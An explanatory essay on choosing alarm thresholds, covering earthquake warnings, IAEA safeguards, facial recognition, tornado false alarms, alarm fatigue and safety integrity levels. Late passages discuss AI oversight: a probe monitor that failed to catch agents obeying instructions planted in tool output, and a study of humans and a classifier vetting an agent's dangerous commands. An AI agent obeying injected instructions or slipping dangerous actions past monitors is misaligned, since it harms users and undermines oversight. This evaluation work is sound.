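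Minson and colleagues expect even users with little tolerance for false alerts to do best with a threshold well below the damage level. Their cost model does not support this when *r* is less than 2, because 1/*r* is then above 50%. Users with *r* below 2 gain little at any threshold, which makes the error less important.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the cost of the action a warning triggers rather than on the kind of user. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* lists nuclear plants among the places where a false warning may be better than a late one. The 2019 study puts the cost of an emergency reactor shutdown at more than $250 million and suggests that early warning may not suit such plants. Both could be right if staff can respond to a warning with something cheaper than a shutdown.

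A low alert threshold also gives people more time to act. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, assumed a system that has no delays but cannot predict how large an earthquake will grow, so it has to wait until the rupture is big enough to justify an alert. For weak shaking 100 kilometres away, this takes about 4 seconds, and the main shear waves take about 29 seconds to arrive, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. For shaking five times as strong at 65 kilometres, the system has to wait about 18 seconds, and by then the waves have almost arrived. Lin (2019), in *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it*, gives a similar example of a rupture that starts near Eureka and runs towards San Francisco, about 200 miles to the south. The city could have 48 seconds' warning of light shaking, but only eight if the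 system waited until it expected very strong shaking.

The cost model assumes that the alert arrives in time, that the action works, and that the hundredth false alert does no more harm than the first. The last assumption is doubtful if false alarms change how people respond later. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019), an article in *Science*, argues that knowledge of people's responses often rests on anecdotes, and recommends public alerts only where the benefits outweigh the risks and users are prepared. Minson and colleagues suggest that false alerts might serve as drills, but acknowledge that there is no robust research on what the public wants. These concerns about people's responses apply much less to a machine that stops automatically.

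The rule doesn't require anyone to put a price on a death or a wrongful accusation, which many would object is impossible. It requires only a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is. Designers who refuse to state this ratio still choose one when they set the threshold. For example, if an alarm sounds only when danger is at least 50% likely, the threshold implies that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it.

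### A ceiling on false alarms

A designer who does not want to estimate costs or base rates can fix the highest tolerable false-positive rate, α, and then look for the detector and threshold that catch the most danger within it:

maximise the detection rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to maximize detection while keeping the false-positive rate at or below α. Their method ranks all possible readings by likelihood ratio and raises an alarm for the highest-ranked ones, adding readings until the false-positive rate reaches α. Readings with higher ratios come first because they give more detection for each false alarm. The cost-based rule also sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the two methods differ only in the value of that threshold.

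The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such a ceiling when it checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount measured. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency's safeguards glossary defines the false-alarm probability as the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. Inspectors set this probability before running the test, generally at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of false anomalies they have to investigate.

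Once the false-alarm ceiling is set, the chance of detecting a loss depends on how accurate the measurements are. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its "significant quantity". Suppose the total measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. A 1% ceiling puts the threshold at about 4.7 kilograms, and a loss of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm 95% of the time. A plant with a standard deviation of 4 kilograms could meet the same ceiling with a threshold of about 9.3 kilograms, but it would detect that loss only 37% of the time.

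The agency has separate targets for detection. When inspectors check only a sample of the items in a store, they commonly choose a low, medium or high probability (20%, 50% or 90%) that the sample will include at least one falsified item. If ten of 100 containers are falsified, they would need to open three, seven or 20 containers respectively. The chance of detection is lower if measurements can miss a falsified container. If a measurement reveals one only 80% of the time, opening 20 containers gives about an 84% chance of detecting at least one.

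The main objection to a ceiling is that it can be arbitrary. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the IAEA's first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. A ceiling also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one plant in 100 has lost 8 kilograms, the 1% ceiling is the best choice for the plant with the larger measurement error when a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If only one in 100,000 has, the same ceiling implies that a miss is about 7,000 times as bad.

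In the agency's defence, a ceiling on the false-alarm rate doesn't require an estimate of how often countries divert plutonium. Nobody knows how often this happens, and any estimate for a particular country would itself be an accusation. Inspectors also set the ceiling in advance, so they can't change it after seeing which countries' plutonium accounts don't balance.

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee a useful detection rate, even for a detector with a good ROC curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activations to predict whether it will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The area under the monitor's ROC curve was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% ceiling on false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. Each case consisted of ten attempts,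 and a false alarm on any of them counted against the ceiling, so the ceiling was much stricter than 5% per attempt. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but catching none of them makes a detection rate above about 8% unlikely.

### Working back from the number of reviewers

If a person has to check every alarm, the number of available reviewers sets a limit. Let *R* be the number of false alarms they can check in a day and *H* the number of harmless cases that the system examines:

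false-positive rate ≤ *R* / *H*

If reviewers can check 200 alarms a day and the system processes a million harmless cases a day, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.02%. The target should be slightly lower because the number of alarms varies from day to day. If false alarms are independent and average 200 a day, nearly half of all days will have more than 200. For only about one day in 50 to have more than 200, the average has to be about 173, which is a false-positive rate of 0.017%.

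The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets a limit of this kind but gives no number. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The policy warns that too long a watchlist may produce more alerts than the available staff can manage, and tells officers to keep it as short as the operation allows. Because the system compares each face with every entry, a shorter list reduces false alerts without raising the threshold, but the system can no longer detect the people left off.

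The number of reviewers has no connection with the amount of harm the system misses. If a company cuts half its reviewers, its "acceptable" false-positive rate halves, although the danger is unchanged. For the detector with averages of 0 and 2, a limit of 0.02% means detecting only about 6% of dangerous cases. A manager who sees only that the team clears its queue every evening would not notice the missed cases.

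However, lowering the threshold without hiring more reviewers can make matters worse. Suppose the company lowers it enough to double the false-positive rate to 0.04%, which raises the detection rate to about 9%, but reviewers still have time for only half of the alarms. If they pick alarms at random, they find about 4% of the dangerous cases, fewer than before. If they start with the highest scores, they are in effect using the old threshold.

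The company can answer the objection by calculating how many more dangerous cases extra reviewers would catch. If there are ten dangerous cases a day, staff for another 200 reviews a day would let the company raise its false-alarm rate from 0.02% to 0.04% and catch about one more dangerous case every four days, or one for roughly every 760 extra reviews. If preventing the harm is worth more than 760 reviews, the company should hire more people. In that case, its limited capacity explains why it used the original rate but doesn't make that rate acceptable.

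### Matching or beating what the system replaces

A new system is clearly better than an old one if it detects at least as much danger, gives no more false alarms and improves on at least one of the two. If it improves one rate and worsens the other, the designer needs the costs again and has to compare the average cost per case:

*b*(1 − *d*)C_M + (1 − *b*)*f*C_F

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. NIST's comparison of new smoke alarms with old ones followed this approach, except that it left out the costs. The earthquake studies use the simplest baseline, which is no warning system at all.

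The British Transport Police apply a version of the test to each deployment. Before authorising one, an officer has to consider whether traditional policing could achieve the same aim. This is hard to answer with numbers. Policing Insight reports that the system UK police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases, whereas people made errors in up to 32.5% and 34% of cases on two standard face-matching tests. These figures measure different tasks, since the system had to find a person in a database and the people had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. A fair comparison would give both the same images and report misses and false matches separately.

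The number of decisions also matters. An officer who compared 20 people a day with photographs of suspects and wrongly stopped 10% of the innocent ones would stop about two innocent people a day. A camera with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about five if 50,000 people walked past. The camera's error rate is a thousand times lower, but it produces more false alerts because it checks thousands of people whom nobody checked before.

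The old system may also have been bad, or nobody may have measured it, in which case beating it proves very little. But rejecting a new system because it falls short of an ideal usually leaves the old one in place, with all its errors. Comparison with the old system is therefore a useful minimum standard, but passing it is a poor reason to stop looking for improvements.

### Who pays for each error

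Adding up losses doesn't show who bears them. A person who gets under a desk for a false earthquake alert loses a few seconds but would have benefited from a true one, so such users can reasonably choose their own thresholds. With facial recognition, the person wrongly stopped bears the harm of the false alarm, while the general public benefits from the arrests. A police force that counts only its officers' time will therefore underestimate C_F and set the threshold too low.

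Costs can also fall unevenly on different groups of innocent people. If a group makes up a share *w* of harmless cases, the overall false-positive rate is:

*f* = *w* × (rate for the group) + (1 − *w*) × (rate for everyone else)

Suppose the ceiling on the overall false-alarm rate, α, is 0.1%, one harmless person in ten belongs to a particular group, and the system raises no false alarms about anyone else. The false-alarm rate for that group could then be as high as 1% without the overall rate exceeding the ceiling. Gao describes a stricter alternative that requires the rate for every group to stay below α.

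### The 0.1% guideline for live facial recognition

In the UK, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends that false alerts from police facial recognition affect no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras "in most scenarios". The guidance bases this figure on operational experience and leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to a senior officer in each force. In *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department had set no threshold for an acceptable proportion of misidentifications, and referred to the College's guidance. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, 13 forces had used the technology by November 2025.

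The British Transport Police adopted the 0.1% figure but measure the false alert rate in two ways, before and after an operator dismisses the alerts that look wrong. Their policy does not specify which measure the 0.1% limit applies to. If the software wrongly flagged 0.5% of passers-by and the operator dismissed four fifths of those alerts, the system would fail by the first measure and just pass by the second.

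The false-alert rate for live facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police is far below the 0.1% limit. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces. At 0.1%, three million faces could have produced 3,000 false alerts. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports ten false alerts and 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people, did not stop the other four and arrested none of them.

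Eight of the ten people were Black. *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025), a response by the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls this disturbing. The police report it responds to had already described the sample as very small and the imbalance as not statistically significant.

Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 40% were, the figure would be about 1%. So the police's claim holds only if nearly half or more of the faces scanned were Black people's. At 40%, the false-positive rate for Black people would have been about six times that for everyone else, but both rates would still have been less than a hundredth of the College's limit,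 so checking against that limit would not have revealed the gap.

The threshold affects how much false-alert rates differ by race. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the force's software at several settings of its similarity score. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, a threshold of 0.60 gave about one false alert per 6,000 people, and 0.64 gave none. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false alerts, and the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. The rate at 0.60 is about a sixth of what the College's figure allows, so a force might lower its threshold into the range where the laboratory found a racial disparity and still comply.

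Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police have used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024 and cite the laboratory's tests as evidence that the system is balanced by ethnicity. This evidence is weak for false alerts, because a test that produces none shows that they are rare but not how they would be distributed between groups. Raising the threshold can even widen the relative gap between groups while reducing the number of people affected. For example, suppose the scores of people who should not trigger an alert are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in one group and 0.5 in another. At a threshold of 2, the false-positive rates are about 2.3% and 6.7%, so the second group's rate is about three times the first's. At a threshold of 3.5, the rates fall to about 0.02% and 0.13%,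 but the second group's rate is nearly six times the first's.

Limiting the false-alert rate for each group would address this. But if the police used one threshold for everybody, they would have to set it for the group with the highest rate, and would miss more people on the watchlist. Separate thresholds would avoid some of those misses but would mean treating people differently by race. The police would also need enough test data from every group to measure its rate. Even so, publishing the number of false alerts and faces scanned for each group would let people see whether a gap exists, which the single figure of 0.1% does not.

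### When each way is defensible

Weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed events is the best method when the probabilities are trustworthy and the people who choose the threshold also bear the consequences, as with earthquake alerts for one's own household or factory. A fixed ceiling on the false-alarm rate makes more sense when the base rate is unknown, or when false alarms affect people who had no say in the threshold. The ceiling should come with a minimum detection rate and, where groups may differ, a limit for each group. It is legitimate to limit a system's current alarms to the number reviewers can handle, provided that somebody also reports how much danger is missed as a result. Basing the rate on an older system's is defensible when both systems have been run on the same cases and the new one will not make far more decisions.

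## How people respond to false alarms

An alarm that calls on a person protects nobody unless that person acts. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds for 90% of fires, but a household that can't tell true alarms from false ones gets up for only half of them. It then responds to just 45% of fires. Designers often fear that false alarms lower this response, as in Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who shouted "wolf" so often for fun that nobody came when a wolf appeared. This "cry-wolf" claim is a chain of four premises:

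1. People notice that many alarms are false.
2. They therefore trust the alarms less.
3. They respond less often or more slowly.
4. More people come to harm as a result.

False alarms do not always reduce trust, worsen responses or lead to harm. For example, a person may distrust an alarm but still check it because checking is easy, or may respond late and still have plenty of time to deal with the danger.

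### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote *Cry Wolf* (1984), warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and later repeated the warning. They showed less fear the second time, judging by bodily measures such as heart rate. This supports the idea that a false alarm weakens the next warning, but people who feel less afraid may still take cover.

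In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a demanding computer task and decide whether to interrupt it when an alarm sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so those whose alarms were true 25% of the time responded to about 25% of them. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or to almost none.

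Psychologists call it probability matching when people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. It is usually a poor strategy. If 25% of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them, the student makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a miss is much worse than a wasted response, responding to every alarm is better.

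Matching can also cancel the benefit of a low threshold. Take again the detector whose harmless scores average 0 and whose dangerous scores average 2, with one dangerous case in 100. If people match exactly and can't tell true alarms from false ones, the share of dangerous cases they respond to is the detection rate multiplied by the predictive value:

| Threshold | Dangerous cases that set off an alarm | Alarms that are true | Dangerous cases that get a response |
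|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 5% | 4% |
| Just above 2 | 48% | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 16% | 54% | 9% |

A threshold of 1 was the best setting when a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming that people respond to every alarm. If they instead respond to alarms only as often as the alarms are true, raising the threshold to just above 2 more than doubles the number of dangerous cases they deal with, even though the detector catches far fewer.

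Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (doing other work while it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance because people who expect the alarm to miss things keep checking for problems themselves.

Wickens and Colcombe compared the effects of misses and false alarms by having student pilots steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots had the help of an alert that was wrong for 20 of every 80 aircraft. Those errors were 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another, where the alert had a lower threshold. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they steered better and judged conflicts more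 accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a designer can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

Their result covers only a small part of the range that matters. The share of false alerts rose from 22% to 28%, staying low because more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course. They note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alerts may be false.

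### The 70% rule

In their 2007 review, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people who had none. They found that when the aid's reliability was below about 70%, people tended to perform worse with it than without it.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and a more formal method. They estimated the break-even point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. The evidence that a break-even point exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

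"Reliability" here means the share of all the aid's decisions, whether to sound an alarm or stay silent, that are correct. When danger is rare, an aid can be highly reliable by this measure even if most of its alarms are false. The cargo scanner that examined 10,100 items was right about 95% of them, far above the break-even point, yet 85% of its alarms were false.

Rein and colleagues applied their 70% break-even point for reliability to the Conflict Probe, a program that warns controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The program's reliability was above the whole confidence interval if they counted a large number of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval if they counted none. They also looked for a break-even point in the false-positive rate and in the predictive value, but found no statistically reliable relationship between either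 measure and performance. A designer therefore cannot convert the 70% figure into a limit on false alarms.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three quarters of its warnings are false by this definition, so researchers can use them to look for a cry-wolf effect where lives are at stake.

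Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regression on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate the effect of false alarms while holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. This effect was about as large as that of warning time. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for a higher detection rate, or the reverse.

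This is evidence of harm, but not of how it came about, because casualty records don't show what people did after a warning. The model allowed for factors such as tornado strength, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways it did not capture, such as how well houses withstand wind. Simmons and Sutter did find the effect with several ways of dividing regions and periods, which makes a fluke less likely.

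In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. The interviews took place within about a month of each event. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. The study's estimate implies that a rise in the ratio from 50% to 75% cuts the odds of acting by about 39%. If 80% of people would act in a county with a 50% ratio, about 71% would act in a county with a 75% ratio.

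Yet 65% of these people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although the official ratio was over 50% in most areas. In the regression, the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their impression did not predict whether they acted. So the study supports a link between false alarms and behaviour but undermines the usual explanation for it.

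Past false alarms may not explain why fewer people took shelter in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so some other difference between those places could have produced the same pattern. The three-year false-alarm ratio also included the year of the event. In two of the 17 events the warning was false, and people may have stayed put because the sky looked harmless. Those false warnings would also have raised the ratio in the counties where few people took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution and call for further studies.

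Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States through four online surveys. On average, respondents estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39%, but the official ratio in their counties was about 87%, and the estimates were almost uncorrelated with the official ratios. The official ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

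Lim and colleagues found no effect. Their sample was large enough that the margins of error allow a fall in the odds of at most about 15% when the false-alarm ratio rises from 50% to 75%, well short of Trainor and colleagues' 39%. A more serious weakness than sample size is that the average county had only about 13 tornado warnings in the five years used to calculate its ratio. Ratios based on so few warnings are partly chance, and this kind of random error tends to hide a real effect.

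The evidence on trust is also mixed. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, which found that false alarms and misses both reduced trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future tornadoes. In Lim and colleagues' own surveys, 44% of people agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during a warning. People may not act as they predict, but these answers give little support to the idea that the public is fed up with false warnings.

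Doubts about accuracy also do not seem to be the main reason people take no action. When people were asked why they had not acted, about three times as many chose "I did not believe the storm was a threat" as chose "I did not believe the alert was accurate".

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers see far more alerts than householders do. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft are likely to pass too close to each other within the next two or three minutes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones no less often and no later, and they did not let more aircraft get too close.

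The main reason seems to be that controllers did not depend on the alert. They were already watching the radar and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The comparison involves only five facilities, too few to rule out a modest effect, but it shows that professionals can work safely with an alarm that is wrong almost half the time.

The share of these alerts that are nuisances is uncertain. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between en route aircraft were nuisances, based partly on how often controllers responded. This method is reasonable for estimating workload, but it could not reveal a cry-wolf effect, because it might count a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

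The American result may not extend to systems with a much higher share of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic control system over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. With only two true alerts, controllers had almost no chance to learn that an alert could be useful, and researchers could measure very little about how controllers responded to true ones.

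### Why the findings differ

People in these studies had very different amounts of other information to check an alarm against. In Bliss's experiment, participants relied mainly on the alarm's known reliability to judge whether it was true. Controllers could look at the radar, and many people under a tornado warning can look at the sky, watch television or ask a neighbour. If checking is quick, people who distrust an alarm can still catch the danger, so they are more likely to respond slightly late than not at all. A slight delay matters much less when they have two minutes to act than when they have five seconds.

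The number of false alarms matters as well as the share of alarms that are false. The students dealt with a stream of alarms in one sitting, whereas people in the south-east had two or three tornado warnings a year in their county. People can easily forget a false alarm from last spring, and they may not know it was false, because nobody officially tells the public afterwards.

People and forecasters also mean different things by "false". In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41% described a false alarm as a justified warning of something that then did not happen, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. Official statistics count a warning as false if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area, but someone who saw the damage on the news may think of it as a close call.

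These differences suggest that the cry-wolf effect is strongest when alarms are frequent, people quickly learn that an alarm was false, checking alarms interrupts other work, and no other source of information is available. This explanation fits the findings, but no single study has tested it directly by varying all four conditions.

### How many alarms one person can handle

People can also fail to respond because there are too many alarms, even if all of them are true. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every two or three seconds, too fast for anyone to read them and decide which mattered.

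The Executive then commissioned a survey of alarm systems in British plants. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a trade body, drew on this work for its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, first published in 1999. For normal operation, the guide treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. An American standard, ISA-18.2, published by the International Society of Automation in 2009, has similar figures:

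| Average per operator | Very likely to be acceptable | Most an operator can manage |
|---|---|---|
| Per ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 |
| Per hour | about 6 | about 12 |
| Per day | about 150 | about 300 |

The limits are based on practical experience and estimates of how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, find the cause and fix it. They do not come from an experiment that showed misses rising sharply above six alarms an hour. Their simplicity is still useful, because a plant can count its alarms without first deciding which were false.

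The limits apply to the total from all of an operator's alarms, so each new detector uses up part of the same allowance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each of Blakely's tampering detectors would give about 29 false alarms a day, which is about a fifth of the acceptable daily load. False alarms from five of them would use nearly all of it. A daily average can also hide a burst of alarms. A hundred alarms in one hour followed by 23 quiet hours would meet the daily limit, but would probably overwhelm the operator when help was most needed.

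Hospitals have the same problem, which they call "alarm fatigue". *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a trial on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center. The ward's monitors had been sounding about 88,000 times a week, or nearly nine times a minute. Many of these alarms stopped by themselves when the patient's heart rate returned to normal, so nurses could safely ignore most of them. Staff widened the heart-rate limits and changed the remaining alarms so that a nurse had to deal with each one.

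The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, to about 10,000 a week. Whalen and colleagues found no cases of harm from missed events, and emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped fell by half. The drop in alarms is convincing because it was so large. The drop in emergency calls is much weaker evidence, since such calls are rare and the study compared one ward before and after the changes. Staff had also made two changes at once, so nurses may have responded better because there were fewer alarms, or because they could no longer wait for an alarm to stop by itself.

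### Approving an AI agent's commands

Some AI systems now ask their users for permission many times an hour. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. These prompts act like an alarm with a very low threshold, because they appear whether or not the command looks dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of them and describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

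If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and there is less to disagree with in a single command.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each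 action in the new "auto mode".

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how their decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so asking them to review every command as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

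The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the cry-wolf claim, since nearly all of the earlier prompts would have been harmless.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would be more likely to see the planted command late, and they might have approved it whenever it appeared. The 5% figure may also be imprecise. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

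Even if the fall is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many harmless prompts. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to protect a computer that wasn't theirs. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A stronger test would show each person several dangerous commands at random points and give some people far fewer harmless prompts than others.

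The test environment could have affected the result in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, or less because none of their own files are at risk. The 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points for these testers, but it may be a poor estimate for an engineer working on a company's live database.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it published the results when announcing that its classifier would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The comparison does not include the classifier's false alarms. The classifier detected 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but its detection rate for subtler ones may be lower, and Anthropic had earlier reported a somewhat lower rate for actions that its agents had actually attempted. These limitations do not come close to explaining a gap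 of 75 percentage points, but someone who does not sell the classifier needs to repeat the comparison.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips approval prompts, so they have no chance to stop a dangerous command at a prompt in those sessions.

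## Reliability specifications and combining several detectors

Some protective systems act without waiting for a person. For example, an automatic valve can cut off the feed to a chemical reactor within seconds when the pressure passes a set limit. Operators can neither ignore the alarm nor stop a mistaken shutdown, and the valve may have to work after years without moving. Engineers specify such a system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act in a real emergency, and its spurious trip rate, which is the number of times a year that it acts without cause.

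These correspond to the miss rate and to false alarms per hour, but the errors have a different source. A smoke alarm may miss a faint fire because the smoke resembles cooking, whereas a shutdown system usually misses an emergency because a part has broken. For example, a valve that has rusted open will fail to close in every emergency, wherever the designers set the threshold.

### Integrity levels

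Designers can calculate a reliability target from the accident rate they will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one emergency in 1,000, or 0.1%.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups such targets into four safety integrity levels:

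| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that face an emergency no more than once a year, and the right-hand column to those that work more often or all the time. Each level also has requirements for design and checking, because the rate at which parts wear out does not predict software errors.

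The levels do not limit spurious trips, so a system that shut down the plant every day without cause could still reach level 4. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, addresses this by requiring designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate.

### Why idle equipment needs testing

If a pump stops, somebody notices. If an emergency valve sticks open, nobody knows until the next emergency or the next proof test, in which staff deliberately make the system act. Suppose a single channel, consisting of a sensor, a controller and a valve, develops such hidden failures at a rate of 0.02 a year, and staff test it every year and repair whatever they find. The chance that it is broken is zero just after a test and about 2% just before the next one. The average is 1%, on the border between levels 1 and 2. In general, for a failure rate λ and a test interval *T*:

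probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

Monthly tests would cut the average to about 0.08%. But if each test took eight hours and the plant kept running without protection, testing would put the system out of action for about 1.1% of the year, more than the fault the tests were meant to find would.

The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure. Suppose that in the yearly test staff check the electronics but never move the valve, so they find only 90% of failures and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The average rises from 1% to 1.9%, and more than half of that comes from the failures the yearly test cannot find.

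### Voting between channels

A second channel can protect against failures of the first, but the designer has to decide what happens when the two disagree. If either channel can shut the plant down, the system misses an emergency only when both fail to detect it. If both have to agree, the system misses an emergency when either one fails to detect it, but a false alarm from one channel cannot cause a shutdown.

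At a time *t* after the last test, each channel is broken with probability λ*t*, and two independent channels are both broken with probability (λ*t*)². The average over the year is (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.013%. This is slightly more than 1% of 1% because both channels are most likely to be broken in the same months, shortly before the test. Testing them six months apart would reduce the average to about 0.008%.

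The table adds an arrangement in which any two of three channels can shut down the plant. It assumes that each channel trips without cause once in ten years and that staff correct the fault within a day.

| Arrangement | Fails on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | one in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.013% | one in 5 years |
| Both of two | 2% | one in 18,000 years |
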